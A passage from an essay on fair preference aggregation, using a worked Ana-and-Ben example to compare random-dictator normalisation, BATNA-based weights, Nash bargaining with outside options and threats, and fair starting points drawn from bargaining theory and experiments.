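### Outcomes that matter without happening

Imaginary outcomes do affect what people get. Suppose Ana and Ben have a second compromise, G, worth 7 to Ana and 3.8 to Ben. With random-dictator weights, C beats G by 11 to 10.8. If A were worth 8 to Ana instead of 10, her gap would fall from 5 to 4 and Ben's relative weight would fall to 0.8, so G would beat C by 10.04 to 9.6.

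The rule doesn't choose A in either case, yet Ana gets the compromise she prefers because she cares less about A. Similarly, Ella lost food because she wanted an elephant she never got.

However, this objection would apply to every normalisation in this family, because each uses a gap between the utilities of two prospects that can't both come about. Even Ana's utility of 4 for C describes how she would respond to a gamble between A and B that nobody will offer her.

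Using a real BATNA as the baseline wouldn't avoid this problem, because if Ana and Ben reach an agreement, their BATNAs never happen either. The difference is that Ben may be able to bring about his BATNA by walking away, but he can't start a lottery that might make him dictator. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to explain why being able to walk away should affect what Ben gets.

### Giving Ben an alternative

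Suppose Ben can leave and get something worth 6 to him, in which case Ana gets 0. The most direct way to make the baseline realistic is to put these BATNAs into the usual formula:

weight = 1 / (utility of the agent's favourite option − utility of the agent's BATNA).

Ben has less to gain than Ana (his gap is 4 and hers is 10), so the formula gives him 2.5 times her weight and B wins. Ana gets 0, which is no better than having no agreement, and Ben gets the whole benefit of cooperating.

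These weights can select an option that someone would refuse. If Ana's BATNA were 1 instead of 0, Ben's relative weight would be 2.25 and the weights would still select B, but Ana would be better off walking away.

Part of the problem is that we measure Ana's gap up to her utility from A, an outcome Ben would never accept. The most she can get while Ben gets at least 6 is 4.86, from a lottery with an 86% chance of C and a 14% chance of A. If we measure her gap up to 4.86 instead, Ben's relative weight is 1.21 and C wins.

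Nash bargaining from the same BATNAs selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of B. Its expected utility is 2.67 for Ana and 8 for Ben, so both gain. Random-dictator weights ignore the BATNAs and select C, which both would also accept, since it gives Ana 4 and Ben 7.

They were lucky, though, because Ben would reject C if his BATNA were worth 7.5. We could then keep the random-dictator weights but require that nobody get less than their BATNA. The best permitted choice would be a lottery with a five-sixths chance of C and a one-sixth chance of B.

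| Rule | Ana and Ben if his BATNA is 6 | Ana and Ben if his BATNA is 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights based on BATNAs | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Nash bargaining from BATNAs | 2.67 and 8 | 1.67 and 8.75 |
| Random-dictator weights | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 (Ben refuses) |
| Random-dictator weights with BATNAs as a floor | 4 and 7 | 3.33 and 7.5 |

Ben's refusal matters only if Ana needs his consent. Countries need each other's consent to sign a treaty, but a council with legal authority over a road can build it without asking every resident. Moral theories can't refuse anything, as we saw when discussing models that treat them as bargainers.

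### When the option to leave makes no difference

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a disagreement point both rules out agreements that would leave somebody worse off and strengthens the position of anyone who has little to gain from agreeing. The last row of the table uses Ben's BATNA only to rule out agreements. Self-interested bargainers may do the same.

To see why, suppose Ana and Ben take turns making offers. Each refusal carries a 10% chance that talks collapse and both get 0. Ben will accept an offer from Ana if it gives him at least 90% of what he would get from his own next offer. Ana has no reason to offer more, and the same applies to Ben's offers to her.

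Only one pair of offers fits this description. Ana offers an agreement worth 5.26 to her and 5.53 to Ben, and Ben offers one worth 4.74 to her and 6.14 to him. Whoever goes first makes their offer and the other accepts it.

Both offers have the same product of gains, about 29.1, because moving from Ana's offer to Ben's multiplies her gain by 0.9 and divides his by 0.9. As the risk of collapse falls towards zero, the two offers move closer together and meet where the product is highest, at 5 for Ana and 5.83 for Ben. This is the Nash solution from a fallback of 0. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that this happens whether the bargainers want to agree because talks might collapse or because they are impatient.

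Now suppose Ben can also leave after refusing an offer, and that leaving is worth 5 to him. Ana is already offering him more than that, so he would be worse off if he left, and she could ignore him if he threatened to leave.

If leaving is worth 7.5 to him, the threat is credible and Ana has to give him 7.5, but no more, so she keeps 3.33. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) state the general principle in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its holder would get from the Nash solution. If one party has an option worth more than that, that party gets the value of the option and the other gets whatever remains.

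With an outside option worth 6 to him, Ben would get 6 and Ana would get 4.86. If we treated that option as the disagreement point instead, Nash bargaining would give him 8 and her 2.67.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish three ways people can fail to agree. Someone can leave for their best alternative, an outside event can end the talks, or the talks can go on forever. If the parties are pushed to agree mainly by the risk of an outside event, the disagreement point is what they would get after that event. If they are pushed mainly by impatience, the disagreement point is what they get while talks continue, and the more patient party does better.

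In a strike, the disagreement point should be what the workers and the firm each receive while the strike lasts. A job elsewhere only sets a minimum on what a worker will accept, although economists often treat it as the disagreement point. So even when people really are bargaining, their best alternatives to a negotiated agreement (BATNAs) may be the wrong baseline for measuring their gains.

The result depends on the details of the procedure. Ben can leave only after refusing an offer from Ana, which gives her a last chance to keep him. If he could leave after she refused his offer, he could present that offer as final, and she would believe him in some equilibria but not in others. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options in a somewhat different model.

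The model also predicts little about larger groups. When three people take turns proposing how to divide something, and each round of delay reduces its value to them by no more than half, any division can be an equilibrium. That limits how much we can learn from the theory about aggregating the preferences of a whole society.

### What bargainers do

Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, call the two rival predictions "split-the-difference" and "deal-me-out". Under split-the-difference, each person gets their outside option plus half of what is left. Under deal-me-out, they divide everything equally unless one person's outside option is worth more than half, in which case that person gets exactly the value of that option.

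Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing £10, both care only about the money, and Ana has no outside option.

| Ben's outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £5 each | £5 each |
| £4 | £3 for Ana, £7 for Ben | £5 each |
| £6 | £2 for Ana, £8 for Ben | £4 for Ana, £6 for Ben |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared these predictions in the laboratory in *An outside option experiment*. They found that the strategic prediction, that an outside option doesn't matter unless its holder would otherwise leave, performed well compared with the conventional one.

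This doesn't show why people behaved that way. They may have recognised that some threats to leave were empty, or they may have thought it fair to divide the money equally unless that would drive somebody away.

Later evidence is mixed. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers often reached inefficient outcomes. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and people with one seemed to expect this. Still, differences in behaviour tended to be larger where the theory predicted larger ones.

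Dufwenberg and his co-authors tested both ideas on informal agreements between people who are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. They tried two versions of each idea, and a version of deal-me-out that accounted for temptation performed clearly best. Together, the experiments give some support to treating an outside option as a floor, but not to the exact outcomes the strategic theory predicts.

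The two rules also create different incentives. Under split-the-difference, Ben gains £2 by raising his outside option from £0 to £4, so he would pay up to £2 to do it. The payment would be wasted, because he never uses the option. Under deal-me-out, raising it would gain him nothing, so he wouldn't pay.

### Threats

What people would really get without an agreement can depend on how much they can hurt each other. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a 1953 model in which Nash let the parties choose the disagreement point. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and they then bargain from the resulting disagreement point. In equilibrium they reach an agreement without carrying out their threats, but the threats determine its terms.

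Suppose Ana and Ben would each get 0 without an agreement, so that Nash bargaining gives them 5 and 5.83. Now let Ben commit to imposing D if talks fail. Ana's fallback drops to −30, and Ben's stays at 0. The product of their gains is 30 × 10 = 300 for B and 34 × 7 = 238 for C. B has the highest product of all, so Ben gets his favourite option and Ana gets 0. He would get B even if imposing D would leave him with −5.

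Nobody wants D, but it has again determined the outcome. Under range normalisation, D did so just because it was on the list of options. Here it does so because Ben can bring it about, which makes it more realistic than the random dictator. Requiring a realistic baseline therefore doesn't prevent D from determining the outcome at Ana's expense.

The threat works only if Ben can commit to carrying it out. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can make such commitments. If talks had already failed and imposing D would lower Ben's utility by 5, he would have no reason to do so.

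We could therefore count only threats that people would want to carry out, but Ben would then benefit from claiming to enjoy D, or even from learning to enjoy it. Random-dictator normalisation had a similar weakness when Ana submitted a harmful option as her favourite, but it would ignore D as long as neither of them submitted it.

### Fair starting points

The philosopher John Rawls held that giving people more because they can make better threats is not a conception of justice. David Gauthier did try to base morality on bargaining, but he put a moral condition on where the bargaining starts. His condition, adapted from a proviso of John Locke's, roughly rules out starting with an advantage that someone gained by making others worse off than they would have been without that person.

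Ben's BATNA of 6 would pass this test if he could earn it by working alone, but not if he could get it only by robbing Ana. His threat to impose D would fail, because Ana would be better off if he weren't there.

This condition removes the reward for threats, but it also makes the baseline less realistic. If Ben would rob Ana without an agreement, a baseline in which he leaves her alone is not what would actually happen. It may still be a fair place to start, but so may the random dictator. Anyone who rejects the realistic baseline as unfair can no longer reject the random dictator only because it was never a real alternative.

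Esteban and Sákovics, by contrast, give power a central role in their theory. They assume that an agreement reflects how the parties would resolve the open conflict that would follow disagreement. They also show that the final agreement can be seen as the limit of a series of partial agreements, each depending on the parties' relative power. This may well describe many negotiations, but a party isn't entitled to something just because it could win it in a fight.

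Animals do especially badly under a baseline that reflects power. They can do far less harm to people than people can do to them, and they can't negotiate. Nobody needs to offer them anything to secure their agreement, however much is at stake for them.

### What consent requires

Despite these problems, a group that depends on voluntary cooperation can't ignore BATNAs. People who would do better by leaving will tend to leave, and those who stay may then lose the benefits of cooperating.

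The forum writer ran into this problem when discussing a person who tortures an elephant at home. An optimiser that counts how much this upsets other people would make the torturer pay more than they could afford, or find another outlet, such as a fake elephant that only appears to suffer. But if there were enough powerful sadists, they might veto any agreement to set up the optimiser. The writer doubted that there were enough, but thought that if there were, it would make sense to design the aggregation around something like the limits on policing that existed before the optimiser.

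This is an argument for using a BATNA as a floor, but not for using it to decide how to share the remaining gains. If Ben's BATNA is worth 7.5, he needs 7.5 to agree. Giving him that instead of choosing C lowers Ana's utility by 0.67. Nash bargaining from their BATNAs would lower it by 2.33 and give Ben more than he needs. In practice she might have to offer him a little over 7.5, especially if his alternatives could improve later.

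Requiring everyone's consent can also make agreement impossible. Suppose Cara's preferences are exactly the reverse of Ana's. Anything better than the fallback for Ana is worse for Cara, so Cara would veto every agreement that benefited Ana. The others could go ahead without Cara only if she lacked the power to stop them.

### When there is no BATNA to use

It is often unclear what would happen without an agreement. In an online discussion of how to compare utilities, one commenter suggested using as the baseline the most that each person can guarantee for themselves, whatever the others do. Another possibility is the equilibrium reached if each person acted only in their own interest, but there may be more than one.

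The commenter was responding to an example with two dollar bills on the ground. You walk past one of them first, and I walk past the other. If you leave yours, I can take both, so the most you can get is $1 and the most I can get is $2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a bargaining rule, gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. With a fallback of $0 each, it gives you $0.67 and me $1.33.

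This seems unfair to you, since you could have just picked up your dollar. The commenter pointed out that each of us can guarantee ourselves $1, so the fallback should be $1 each. Neither of us can then gain without the other losing, so we both keep our dollars. A realistic fallback gives the better answer here.

This approach works because we know what each person can do alone. The commenter thought it was less natural for voting, or for aligning an AI with several users, because knowing everyone's utilities doesn't tell us which actions to consider. The original table for Ana and Ben has the same limitation, since it lists what they can choose together but not what either could do alone.

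For such cases, the commenter suggested using the random dictator as the disagreement point, or an equal division if the problem is sharing resources. The complaint that the random dictator was never the BATNA is much weaker here, because there is no identifiable BATNA to use instead.

### Aggregating fewer things

The forum user who proposed dividing the world into smaller projects responded differently, arguing that people need to aggregate their preferences when they build something together but don't need a say in everything else the others do. The user compared a person's own life to a machine with only one builder.

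Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose between A, B and C, and also a colour for Ana's house. The right colour is worth an extra 20 to Ana, while Ben very slightly prefers a different one. As dictator, Ben would choose B and the colour he prefers, so Ana's gap rises from 5 to 15. Ben's gap is still about 5, so he now gets about three times Ana's weight. Ana gets the colour she wants, but B now beats C by 30 to 25.

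Ana has lost influence over the shared decision because she cares about her own house. The random dictator gave Ben power over the house that he doesn't actually have, and perhaps shouldn't. If we leave the house out, both gaps are 5 again and C wins. Limiting the dictator to shared decisions removes one kind of unreal outcome from the baseline, and we don't need to know anybody's BATNA to do it.

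But it can also prevent useful trades between projects, like the one that Jenny's two moral theories made between her two decisions.

Dividing up the world also requires deciding what belongs to whom. Whether Ella can have an elephant of her own depends on how much food she starts with, and how to divide the food between her and Finn was the original question. The forum user preferred people to control their own resources, because those who rely on others' concern get what they need only conditionally. This is a reason to give everyone something, but it doesn't determine how much.

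The forum writer also did not want to give up preferences that cross these boundaries. When the user argued that smaller projects would disrupt normal life less, the writer replied that the disruption was part of the appeal. Someone also has to decide whether the tortured elephant's treatment is a private matter before the aggregation starts, and its owner and the people who want to protect it will disagree about that too.
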